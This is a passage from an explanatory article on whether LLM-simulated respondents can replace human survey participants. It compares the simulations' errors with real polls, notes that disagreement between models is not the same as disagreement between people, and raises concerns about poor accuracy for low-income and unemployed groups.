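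Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models preference questions about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's top answers settled quickly over repeated sampling, but there was little agreement between models even on the most probable answers. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the question.

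These results are compatible, because models could write similar metaphors and still favour different airlines. But differences between models are a poor substitute for differences between people. If six of ten models always choose one airline and four always choose another, the 60–40 split reflects how the models were trained and would match passengers' choices only by chance. A user who relied on a single model would see the same airline chosen every time.

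### What the simulations are good for

Simulated respondents are fast and cheap, and on familiar subjects they can be fairly accurate. Verasight, which surveys real people and so competes with synthetic polls, tested common industry methods in four experiments. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points in 14 Senate races in 2026, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. That gap is small for data that needed no new interviews.

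In the company's experiments, errors reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and neither more data nor bigger models helped. This makes the method less useful, because it does best on questions pollsters have already asked. Jang and colleagues make the same point about stated distributions, whose accuracy nobody can check in advance for a new population without survey data.

Better models may narrow the gap. In SimBench, scores rose steadily with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference, perhaps because people often answer such questions by habit or impulse.

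Whether the flattening matters depends on the use. Simulated respondents who agree with each other too much can still help a researcher find confusing questions before a survey, because real people will answer the final version. In simulated business experiments, models usually reproduced the direction of published effects even when the spread of their answers was wrong, which may be enough to choose which experiment to run. The direction isn't enough to estimate how many people will refuse a vaccine or abandon a form, because these estimates depend on the minority answers that tuning makes rare.

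The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. Ratto's results suggest that a government consulting simulated citizens would get the least accurate answers for people with low incomes or no work. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing real participants could deprive such people of a say in decisions about them. The Pew Research Center regards asking real people for their views as a core purpose of polling, so its similar objection would hold even if the models improved.
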